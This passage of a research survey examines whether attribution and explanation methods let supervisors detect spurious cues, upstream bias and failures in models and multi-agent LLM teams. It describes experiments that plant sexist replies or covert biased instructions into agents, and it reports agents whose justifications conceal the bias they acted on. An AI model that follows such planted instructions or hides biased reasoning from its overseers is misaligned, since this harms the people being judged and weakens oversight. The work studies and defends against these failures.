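This agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, and it shows what a developer would have to disclose along with an attribution. But Günther and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can count as informative while telling us little. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, and an explanation that excludes a few of its possible behaviours may not answer the supervisor's question. Their results also cover only tabular data, and nobody has a comparable limit for a language model that merges ten documents.

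Some explanations are informative even for trees of unlimited depth. One is the nearest case with a different output, since every closer case must have the same output. Another is a rule that holds without exception across a range of cases. These closely resemble the smallest change and the guaranteeing set in Bassan and colleagues' table, both of which are hard to compute for ensembles. In practice, programs search for a nearby case without proving that it is the nearest, so they can't guarantee that every closer case has the same output.

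### Validating an explanation for one purpose

Oh reads the impossibility theorem as a reason to choose methods for particular tasks and test them on those tasks. This is consistent with the proof, which does not rule out that SHAP works well on a given model. In Oh's main example, researchers used attention and attribution maps to study how a model recognised type 2 diabetes in images of the pancreas. The maps led them to measure the distance between fat cells and the clusters of cells that produce insulin, which they found was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes.

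That measurement tests a claim about the pancreas, not about the model. To validate an attribution of an aggregator, a supervisor would have to change inputs in a sample of cases and compare the results with what the attribution predicted. This could save many runs later if new cases resemble the tested ones. Oh admits that the argument relies on a single case study and doesn't specify how much validation is enough.

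The supervisor would also have to repeat the tests after each retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs carry overlapping information, no method can rank every input, match each model and stay the same across retraining. This is because equally good models can rank such inputs in opposite orders. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models makes the rankings much steadier and reports interchangeable inputs as tied, but the average may not describe the one model a company has deployed.

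### Training a model so that its attributions hold

Madsen and colleagues narrow the class of models by design. They require an attribution to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and they require training to have prepared the model for that intervention. In their language model, Steerling-8B, the last step adds up contributions from concepts and a remainder. The score $\ell_y$ for each possible next word fragment $y$ is exactly

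$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains. Changing a concept's strength at this step changes the score by a predictable amount. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, because the reader knows that the step is linear. The price seems moderate, with average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times as much computation.

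Someone supervising a model that reads several documents needs to know how the documents affected the concepts, and the part of the network that maps documents to concepts isn't linear. To attribute an output to the prompt, Madsen and colleagues use Integrated Gradients, with the model's learned mask as the reference value. This method is still complete and linear, so the theorem still applies unless training has limited how the network responds to its inputs. In training, the model sees either a word or a mask, never the blends that make up the path between them, although Madsen and colleagues describe that path as one the model was trained on. None of their four interpretability measures tests these input attributions. Masking a whole document and running the model again is a simpler check, and their training makes it more trustworthy.

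## Testing explanations on models whose behaviour is known

The impossibility theorem shows that attributions can mislead, but experiments are needed to measure how often they do for the models people train. In the usual experiment, researchers build a model that relies on a particular cue, run it to confirm that it does, and then check whether an explanation points to the cue.

### Planting a cue

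*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a simple test. The researchers pasted a coloured square into the corner of some of the dog photos in a training set, varying the proportion from none to all, and trained classifiers to tell dogs, ships and cars apart. They then pasted the square onto photos of ships and explained the classifiers' outputs. As the proportion of dog photos with the square rose, so did the share of the explanations' highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it.

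Testing an explanation by adding a cue to the inputs is informative only if the researchers know whether the model uses the cue. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) adds a bright pixel to images of one class and counts any shift of the attributions towards that pixel as an error. This is correct if the model ignores the pixel, but if the model learned to use it, faithful attributions should shift towards it.

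Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured how much each model relied on a spurious cue before they applied any explanation method. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model had assigned to another class, added the cue, and counted how often the model switched to the cue's class. They called a model defective if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

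A similar check works on models that nobody has tampered with. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers using examples in which a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. A model that relies on the cue will predict the cue's usual label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent.

### Heatmaps that point to an unused tag

Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class, and tested three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps score each pixel. Concept scores measure how sensitive an output is to a concept the user defines with examples, such as a particular bone. Training-example rankings list the training images that most influenced an output.

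When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. But they also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. The table shows each heatmap's similarity to an ideal one that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dog photos, model uses tag | Dog photos, model ignores tag |
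|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On dog photos, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored the tag than when the model relied on it. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses it. On hand X-rays, the heatmaps mostly failed to show the blurred background even when the models relied on it, and their similarity to the ideal heatmap was only 0.13 to 0.21.

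A supervisor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of defective and sound models on tag-free images. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert anyone, but on hand X-rays, three of the four methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. Interpreting that difference would require the same comparison between two sound models, whose heatmaps may also be rather different.

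Concept scores raised fewer false alarms. They revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes only when the user tested for those cues, and they did not reveal reliance on the blur. Scores for the ordinary medical concepts looked the same in defective and sound models. Training-example rankings could also reveal reliance on a cue only if the user picked an image containing it. Worse, a common quality measure for these rankings, the share of top-ranked examples from the correct class, improved when the model was defective.

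Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
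|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the defective model. Without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop a deployment.

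### Replacing the human reader with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a partly contrary result by using a classifier to evaluate the explanations instead. For each planted cue, they trained 100 defective and 100 sound models to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of model using explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance.

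Every kind of explanation scored above chance. Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the other. Influential training examples scored between 0.68 and 0.89, and extracted concepts between 0.57 and 0.74.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. Cardozo and colleagues applied both approaches to artificial heatmaps, some ideal and some pure noise. The similarity between the heatmaps of defective and sound models was 0.99 for the ideal heatmaps and 1.00 for the noise, so it hardly distinguished ideal heatmaps from noise. The classifier's accuracy was 0.82 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.51 for the noise. Two sets of heatmaps can therefore differ in useful ways even when their similarity score is high.

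The larger reason is that the classifier, unlike the participants in the human study, learned from many explanations, each labelled as coming from a defective or a sound model. The defective models all relied on the same cue that the classifier was later tested on, so the cue was not new to it, even when absent from a test image. Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see the information the classifier used. Their result is useful to a company that wants to screen many models for a bias it can already reproduce, but not to someone who has one model and no idea what might be wrong with it.

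It is also unclear what the classifier detected. An ideal heatmap shows no sign of the defect when the image comes from an unrelated class and contains no cue. As expected, the classifier scored 0.49 on artificial heatmaps of this kind. On real heatmaps of such images, it scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for the second set of shapes. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a false cue changes how a model processes even unrelated images, but the classifier may instead have detected some other trace of the way they trained the two groups of models.

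### Flagging unusual reliance

A supervisor can look for an unknown cue by comparing each output with the model's usual behaviour. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers that combine an image and a text. Its method searches for small edits to both inputs that change the prediction, and uses the edited pair as the reference. It then restores the original image alone, the original text alone, and both together. The effect of restoring each input alone is that input's contribution. The interaction is the effect of restoring both, minus the two separate contributions.

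The method was first tested on classifiers trained to rely on a known input. Each case paired a picture of a coloured digit, which stood for one number, with a text record containing another. One classifier learned to report the number from the picture, and another the number from the text. The method correctly identified the dominant input in every case tested.

To find shortcuts, Hasić and colleagues compared each prediction's three contributions with those of a reference population and flagged the unusual ones. They planted a small corner marker in 2% of the digit images and a hospital marker in 6% of a set of chest X-ray studies. The AUROC for distinguishing shortcut cases from ordinary ones was 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays. The method did not need a description of the markers. But these shortcuts were rare, and the researchers acknowledge that a common one may look typical.

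### Finding unfair predictions by swapping group terms

Planted cues are usually strong and artificial. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied biases that language models had picked up from ordinary text, in classifiers that label online comments as toxic or not. To measure the bias of a single prediction, they replaced the words that identify a social group with words for other groups:

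$$\mathrm{IU}(x)=\Big|f(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}f\big(x^{(g')}\big)\Big|.$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the label the model originally chose, $g$ is the group mentioned, $G$ is the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten to mention group $g'$. Suppose a model labels a comment about Muslims toxic with a probability of 0.90, and the probability falls to 0.70 when the comment is rewritten to mention Christians and to 0.80 when it is rewritten to mention Jews. The average for the other groups is 0.75, so the unfairness is 0.15.

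One study tested 16 variants of common explanation methods on five language models and two datasets, covering racial, gender and religious bias. For each prediction, it took the largest attribution, ignoring sign, to a word indicating a group, and measured how well the size of that attribution correlated with the prediction's unfairness. For race, the best correlation was 0.66 for BERT, a small text classifier, and 0.32 for Qwen3-4B, a chat model. The best methods were occlusion, which is leave-one-out applied to words, and methods that measure the overall size of a word's gradient.

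Although low, a correlation of 0.32 was enough to separate the more unfair predictions from the fairer ones. When Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the largest gradients at group words, the average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in that half and 0.09 in the other. Asking a language model worked much less well. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its 4,000 answers as influenced by stereotypes, and those 86 were fairer on average than the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, with an average unfairness of 4.42 points against 2.35 for the others.

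The gradient result may partly reflect the model's confidence. When a model is almost certain of a label, gradients can be close to zero for every word, and swapping the group also changes the model's output very little. Wang and colleagues report that raw attributions worked better than attributions rescaled within each comment, which fits this explanation.

Occlusion's success is also less surprising than it looks, because deleting a group word is much like replacing it. A supervisor with a list of group words could swap them instead, which takes one or two extra runs of the model per comment, while occlusion takes one per word. Explanations are more useful when the list is incomplete. In one test, the researchers measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender but checked attributions only for pronouns such as "he" and "her", and detection was nearly as good.

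Explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues compared default models with versions adjusted to reduce bias, ranking them by their average attribution to group words on up to 500 comments. No explanation method consistently matched the ranking from swapping those words in the same comments. They suggest that reducing a model's bias can also change its attributions in general, so the same score no longer means the same thing in two models. A supervisor can use attributions to decide which of one model's outputs to check first, but they aren't a reliable way to decide which vendor's model is fairer.

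They also used attributions in training, penalising models for relying on group words. This reduced several measures of bias with little loss of accuracy. After this training, occlusion could still be used to find the remaining unfair predictions, but attention weights were much less useful.

A small audit with six annotators and 48 comments tested whether people could use the explanations. The annotators rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with the measured unfairness when they saw occlusion scores without their plus or minus signs, and at 0.34 when they saw the same scores with signs. The correlation was only 0.12 for the explanation they found easiest to interpret, a version of gradient size. The annotators knew they were looking for racial bias, so they resembled the people Adebayo and colleagues had warned. The audit had no group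 without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations added to reading the comment.

### Faithfulness scores and bias detection

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the more faithful methods were better at finding bias. The table gives comprehensiveness (how many percentage points the output falls when the top-ranked words are masked) and the correlation with unfairness for race.

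| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: bias detection | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: bias detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.1 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Occlusion | 13.2 | 0.62 | 20.1 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged | 10.7 | 0.45 | 14.2 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 6.0 | 0.21 | 11.5 | 0.02 |
| Gradient size | 4.8 | 0.50 | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Attention | 4.5 | 0.62 | 10.3 | 0.14 |
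| Occlusion without signs | 0.8 | 0.66 | 22.5 | 0.26 |

For BERT, DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network's layers, was the most faithful method as measured by comprehensiveness, but it was only moderately good at finding bias. Occlusion without signs was nearly the least faithful on the same measure but the best at finding bias. Sufficiency scores also showed no clear relation to bias detection. Across all 15 methods tested on each model, the correlation between comprehensiveness and bias detection, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.2 for BERT and 0.5 for Qwen3-4B. Faithfulness scores are therefore somewhat informative, but they are a poor way to choose a method for finding bias.

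One reason is that comprehensiveness depends on the ranking of every word, whereas finding bias depends only on the attribution to the group word, so a method can be right about that word and wrong about the others. Comprehensiveness is also measured by masking words, and bias by swapping groups. Finally, dropping the signs of the attributions places words that counted strongly against BERT's label near the top of the ranking, and masking those words makes the model more confident in its label.

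### Telling apart models with equal accuracy

Two models can be equally accurate and make mostly the same decisions while relying on different inputs, such as income in one and sex in the other. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that a good explanation should reveal the difference, and that common ways of grading explanations discourage this. Some measures compare the ranking and signs in an explanation with those of a linear model's weights. If one model weights two inputs 0.7 and 0.3 and another weights them 0.5 and 0.3, the same explanation gets the same grade for both, because the ranking and signs of the weights are the same.

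Their alternative, AXE, grades an explanation by how well the inputs it names predict the model's decisions:

1. Take the input or inputs that the explanation ranks highest for one case.
2. Find the recorded cases that are most similar on those inputs alone.
3. Predict the model's decision from its decisions on those similar cases.
4. Repeat for every case and report the share of correct predictions.

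Suppose a lender's model approves men and refuses women. If the explanation for a refused woman names her sex, the cases most similar to hers in that respect are other women, all refused, so a prediction based on them is right. If the explanation names her income, the similar cases include both approved men and refused women, so the prediction is often wrong.

This matters for audits because developers can build models whose explanations look fair when their decisions are not, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten such models, which decided credit and criminal-justice cases by sex or race. For every model, AXE scored the explanation naming the true factor (0.96 to 1.00) above the one naming a harmless decoy (0.68 to 0.77). Two tests similar to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which alter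 inputs and observe the output, failed on three and seven of the ten models respectively.

The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, so the experiment shows that AXE can recognise a correct explanation, not that SHAP or LIME would produce one. The models were also easy cases, since each depended on a single factor that almost perfectly predicted its decisions.

AXE is less reliable when inputs are redundant. If assessors A and B always agree and the rule copies A's score, AXE gives full marks to an explanation that names B. Because AXE uses only the recorded cases and the model's decisions on them, it gives an explanation the same grade for any two models that made the same decisions on those cases, even if one used A's score and the other used B's.

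## Whether a faithful attribution reveals that an input was biased

A hospital tag misleads a classifier that has learned to rely on it. With upstream bias, the aggregator may work exactly as its designers intended on an input that was already wrong. The case for using attributions against this kind of bias rests on four premises:

1. The attribution is faithful.
2. The biased input visibly influences the output.
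3. Its influence looks different from that of a sound input.
4. The supervisor notices the difference and acts on it.

Only experiments with people can test the last premise. But the argument can fail before anyone looks at the explanation, because even an exact attribution may assign a biased input no influence, or the same influence as an unbiased one.

### Honest and biased panels with the same attributions

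Suppose the panel takes the mean and the reference value is 5. The table compares four situations, and the attributions are exact in all of them.

| Situation | Scores given (A, B, C) | Scores without bias | Attributions | Output | Output without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C honestly disagrees | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 1, 1, −1 | 6 | 6 |
| C marks the candidate down | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 1, 1, −1 | 6 | 8 |
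| A and B mark the candidate up | 8, 8, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, −1 | 6 | 2 |
| All three mark the candidate down | 5, 5, 5 | 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 8 |

A manager can't tell the first three situations apart, because the scores, output and attributions are the same in each. When A and B are biased, C stands out despite being the only honest assessor.

C's bias lowered the output by 2, yet C's attribution is −1. To see why, let $x$ be the score an assessor gave, $x^*$ the score the same assessor would have given without bias, $r$ the reference value and $n$ the number of assessors. Then

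$$\frac{x-r}{n}=\frac{x^*-r}{n}+\frac{x-x^*}{n}.$$

The left side is the attribution, and the right side is the contribution of an unbiased score plus the effect of the bias. For C, these two terms are +1 and −2. The attribution gives only their sum, −1, and an unbiased score of 2 would give the same attribution.

In the last row, bias makes the output 3 points too low, but every attribution is zero because every score equals the reference value. A bias that moves an input's score towards the reference value makes that input look less influential, so a supervisor who checks only the largest attributions will miss the bias.

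### What a supervisor needs besides the attribution

One remedy is to compare the attribution with one from a fair case. Suppose the manager sends C the same application with a different school on it, and C gives it an 8. C's attribution is then +1 instead of −1. The reference value cancels out, so the difference of 2 points is exactly the effect of the bias on the output. The manager could also see the bias in the scores themselves, which differ by 6 points. The attribution adds only how much that difference changed the output, which is more useful when the aggregator is harder to follow than a mean.

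Without such a pair, the manager can compare C's average score for candidates from the school with C's average for everyone else. A gap could mean that C is biased or that the school's candidates are weaker. Comparing C with A and B helps if A and B are fair, but not if all three share the bias.

Outcome data can expose a shared bias. If hires from the school who scored 5 do their jobs as well as hires from elsewhere who scored 8, the panel has been marking the school's candidates down. Collecting outcome data takes time, and the people the panel rejected usually have no outcomes to compare.

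The manager can also look at how the input was made. C's notes might mention the school. If C is a language model, its prompt might contain the bias. If the input is a document, its author might have a stake in the answer.

### Planting a biased agent in a team

Researchers who study teams of language models can create the fair comparison case themselves. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) ran teams of five agents, all using the same model, on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a person earns over $50,000, will reoffend, or will return to hospital. Each task had 1,000 cases, balanced between men and women. The researchers replaced selected agents' replies with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, plus a sexist justification, and compared the result with a run that used the same random seed but left the replies unchanged.

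They tested five network shapes. In a chain, each agent sees only the previous agent's reply, and the last agent decides. In a cycle, the last reply goes back to the first agent, which decides. In a star, a central agent consults four others. In the other two networks, every agent sees the replies of three or four other agents over several rounds, and the majority decides.

The gap between men and women is the difference in the share of positive cases that the team gets right. For Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the bias most, a single biased reply in a chain widened this gap by up to 0.70. The largest change was 0.61 in the cycle and 0.25 in the fully connected network, where it took four biased agents out of five.

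In the star, where the biased replies came from mattered more than how many there were. A biased first reply from the centre changed about 27% of the other agents' decisions and 22% of the centre's own final decisions. Biased replies from one to three outer agents changed almost no decisions, and biased replies from all four changed about 13.5%.

Voting explains part of the difference between network shapes, since only the two densely connected networks used it. In one of them, four biased replies changed 10% of Qwen3-8B's individual decisions but only 5% of the team's. Individual agents also changed their decisions less often in these networks than in chains, so voting doesn't explain all of the difference.

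The experiment also bears on whether biased influence looks different from sound influence. When Chataigner and colleagues planted random replies instead of sexist ones, Qwen3-8B again changed many decisions, but in no consistent direction. The bias could therefore be identified from the direction of the influence but not its amount, and only over many cases by someone who already knew to compare men with women.

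The agents' justifications did not reveal the bias either. In a sample of initially correct income predictions that agents reversed in the direction of the bias, they dismissed women's education and investment gains as insufficient and accepted weaker evidence for men. Some explicitly rejected reasoning from gender but still reversed their decision. To a supervisor, the final reply would look like an ordinary weighing of evidence.

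Passing through another agent may even make a bias more likely to change the final decision. In the cycle, the decision changed in about 14% of cases when the biased reply came from the agent immediately before, and in 28% when it came from one agent further back. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the intermediate agent made the sexism less obvious by paraphrasing it. They planted very blunt statements, so a subtle bias could have a different effect.

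Models also responded differently to the planted bias. Gemma-4-26B-A4B tended to move away from it in chains and cycles. With Gemma-4-12B, a biased reply just before the end of a chain changed up to 20% of final decisions but barely changed the gap between men and women, because the changes largely cancelled out.

### When a team amplifies or damps bias

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, put the bias in the prompt instead. Agents predicted whether students would pass a course, and some had a covert instruction to favour female or male students in borderline cases. The researchers measured the resulting shift as

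$$\text{FBS}=(b_f-r_f)+(r_o-b_o),$$

where $b$ is the predicted failure rate without the instruction and $r$ the rate with it, for the favoured group $f$ and the other group $o$. If the instruction lowers the favoured group's rate from 40% to 30% and raises the other's from 35% to 40%, the shift is 0.15.

They compared a single predictor, a predictor helped by an agent that summarises patterns in the data, and a larger system that adds a conventional statistical model and a judge. The larger system uses the statistical model's prediction when it agrees with the language model's, and the judge decides when the two disagree. The table shows the shift towards female students in mathematics.

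| Model | Predictor alone | Biased predictor, honest summariser | Larger system, only predictor biased | Larger system, sum of three separate biases | Larger system, all three agents biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.476 | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
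| Qwen3.6+ | 0.296 | 0.183 | 0.044 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that teams amplify bias beyond the sum of their members' biases, but this was true of only two of the five models, and only marginally of GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3, the combined shift was almost double the sum, so an auditor who tested its agents one at a time would have predicted only about half of their joint effect. For the other three models, the combined shift was smaller than the sum. The evidence that the larger system dampens bias is more consistent. With only the predictor biased, its shift was on average 74% smaller than that of the predictor and summariser, because a biased prediction affects the result only if the statistical model's prediction differs and the judge chooses the biased one.

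Other experiments also found that bias doesn't grow in simple proportion. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) simulated discussions among Llama 3.2 agents. Greater exposure to stubbornly biased agents shifted neutral agents' opinions nonlinearly, and the agents' written justifications became more alike. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) passed questions through agents in different roles, and the last agent was markedly more biased than the first for every model tested.

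In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make a decision after reading the arguments of five others, some of which argued for a wrong answer. Most of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, stayed accurate with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. Longer arguments for the wrong answer also reduced accuracy more. If four peers mislead the agent, removing any one still leaves a misleading majority, so leave-one-out attribution may assign each of them little influence.

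There is some evidence that an agent relies on bad inputs less firmly than on good ones. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, asked small reasoning models to choose among conflicting solutions to competition mathematics problems, then asked again with the chosen answer shown once and its strongest rival shown twice. The models abandoned 59.8% of their incorrect choices but only 19.1% of their correct ones. Much of this 40.7-point gap came from asking twice, since repeating the question unchanged still gave a gap of 32.5 points. The method probably works less well for bias, because a second reading can catch the mistake in a wrong proof, while a biased score of 2 looks the same as an honest one.

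### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

In the related field of failure attribution, researchers try to find which agent caused a team to fail and at which step. The standard benchmark, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed runs, 58 from a hand-built team and 126 from teams that an algorithm assembled. Experts marked the *decisive error* in each log, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

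Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, use one agent to turn the log into a graph of what each action took from earlier ones. Another agent works backwards from the failure and moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm from the log that the error was already there. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also trace how errors spread, look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, and ask a language model which correction would have prevented the failure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the methods had no access to the right answer to the original task.

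| Method | Algorithm-built teams: step | Algorithm-built teams: agent | Hand-built team: step | Hand-built team: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first or the last step, whichever does better | 15.9 | – | 12 | – |
| Opus-5 reads the whole log | 46.4 | 67.2 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| Bakish and colleagues, with Opus-5 | 55.2 | 71.2 | 29.3 | 63.8 |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 50.0 | 66.7 | 32.8 | 74.1 |

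The first row comes from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), which argues that researchers should report only the gain over such rules. By that standard the newer methods are clearly useful, but they still miss the exact step in nearly half of the easier logs and two thirds of the harder ones. Runs with several agents seem to be the main difficulty. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs from its tests on a successor benchmark because attribution on them is nearly saturated.

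*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the source of information from the point where an error entered. In its example, a program correctly reports that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the team gives that answer. Tracing the answer to the program's output would be faithful, but it would direct suspicion at the only correct source.

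BLADE therefore estimates which earlier messages each decision relied on and checks whether the decision introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. Adding the estimated links alone gave mixed results, but adding the checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of logs examined.

The birthplace error is visible because the log contains the correct output right before the misreading. Upstream bias often leaves no such evidence. For example, the aggregator uses C's 2 faithfully, and nothing in the log contradicts it.

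Failure attribution also starts from a run already known to have failed, whereas a biased output usually looks normal. Naagarajan and Streif tried to detect failures that raise no error, using customer-service agents for airlines and shops. Their detector measures how far an agent's internal activity lies from its average in runs known to have succeeded. It had an AUROC of 0.787, while a language model asked whether each run had failed scored 0.433, no better than guessing. If 5% of runs fail, three quarters of the detector's alerts would be false at the setting they chose. The detector still worked when about 30% of its reference runs were unnoticed failures, but if a bias were present in every run, it would have no unbiased runs to compare against.

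### Replaying a step or reading the transcript

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step by keeping everything before it, letting the same model choose its action again, and continuing to the end. Repeating this many times shows how much the chance of a bad outcome changes. Because later steps also run again, even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new choice still makes a statistically clear difference.

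When a failure requires two mistakes together, the tool estimates Shapley values. In a simulated run with such a failure, the two responsible steps got 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step got about zero. The total was 0.909, and the true value was 0.91. Shah checked accuracy only on simulated runs with known causes.

The method misses systematic bias because each new choice comes from the same model with the same instructions. An assessor that always takes six points off one school will do so again, so the outcome won't change and the method will find no effect at that step. Developers could expose the bias by using the tool to force a different action or swap in another model, but they would have to supply the fairer alternative.

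Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid rerunning anything. Their method, SLIC, works from one transcript:

1. Find the statements in the output that earn points under a grading scheme.
2. Have a language model trace each statement back to the earlier statements that support it.
3. Work out which groups of agents would have been enough to produce it.
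4. Divide its points by the Shapley value.

Suppose a diagnosis is worth 10 points, and either C alone or A and B together could supply it. The Shapley values are 6.67 for C and 1.67 each for A and B. On 50 medical questions answered by three agents, SLIC's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out. SLIC used one-seventh as many model calls as the exact calculation.

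Jiang and colleagues also considered a team in which every agent has an identical clone. The correlation for leave-one-out fell to zero, as expected with duplicates. SLIC's reported correlation (0.814) and error (6.61) were exactly the same as without clones, which suggests that the researchers reused the earlier results instead of running SLIC on the enlarged team. The test is therefore poor evidence that SLIC handles duplicates in practice.

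For a supervisor worried about bias, the larger problem is that the grading scheme determines the points, so an agent that supplies a slanted statement gets full credit if the scheme rewards it. In four other workflows, Jiang and colleagues corrupted one agent at a time and compared the damage with SLIC's values. The average correlation was 0.87 for medium and strong corruption but only 0.61 for weak corruption, which more closely resembles a slight bias. They also found that some agents contributed little to the answer but could ruin it when corrupted.

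### Failures without a single cause

Looking for a single decisive error assumes that one exists. Suppose the three assessors who each marked an 8 down to a 5 hire anyone with a mean score of at least 7. Correcting one assessor's score raises the mean only to 6, while correcting any two raises it to 7. All three assessors were biased, but no single assessor made the decisive error as Who&When defines it.

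Real failures often lack a decisive step too. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed customer-service runs and found a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and by convention the label goes on the point where it gave up. The proportion varies widely, reaching 87.4% for one set of telecom tasks. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) add in *VerifyMAS* that some errors, such as poor coordination, are visible only across the whole log, not in any one agent's part.

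Experts disagree about the causes as well. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 failed runs. Three specialists were asked to mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. For example, one specialist might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with writing code first. The specialists could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may concern minor errors.

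Low scores on Who&When reflect its single-answer format, not weak models, according to In and colleagues. They instead compare a model's ranking of suspect steps with a ranking by how many specialists marked each step. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on algorithm-built teams and 0.44 on a hand-built one, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. The format explains some of the difficulty, but 0.44 is far from agreement with the specialists, and the hand-built team's runs were about four times as long as those of the algorithm-built teams.

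## Whether human supervisors find bias with the help of explanations

Attributions can help against upstream bias only if someone notices that an input's influence looks wrong and acts on it. European law also relies on people to do this, and several experiments have tested how well they do it.

### What European law asks of supervisors

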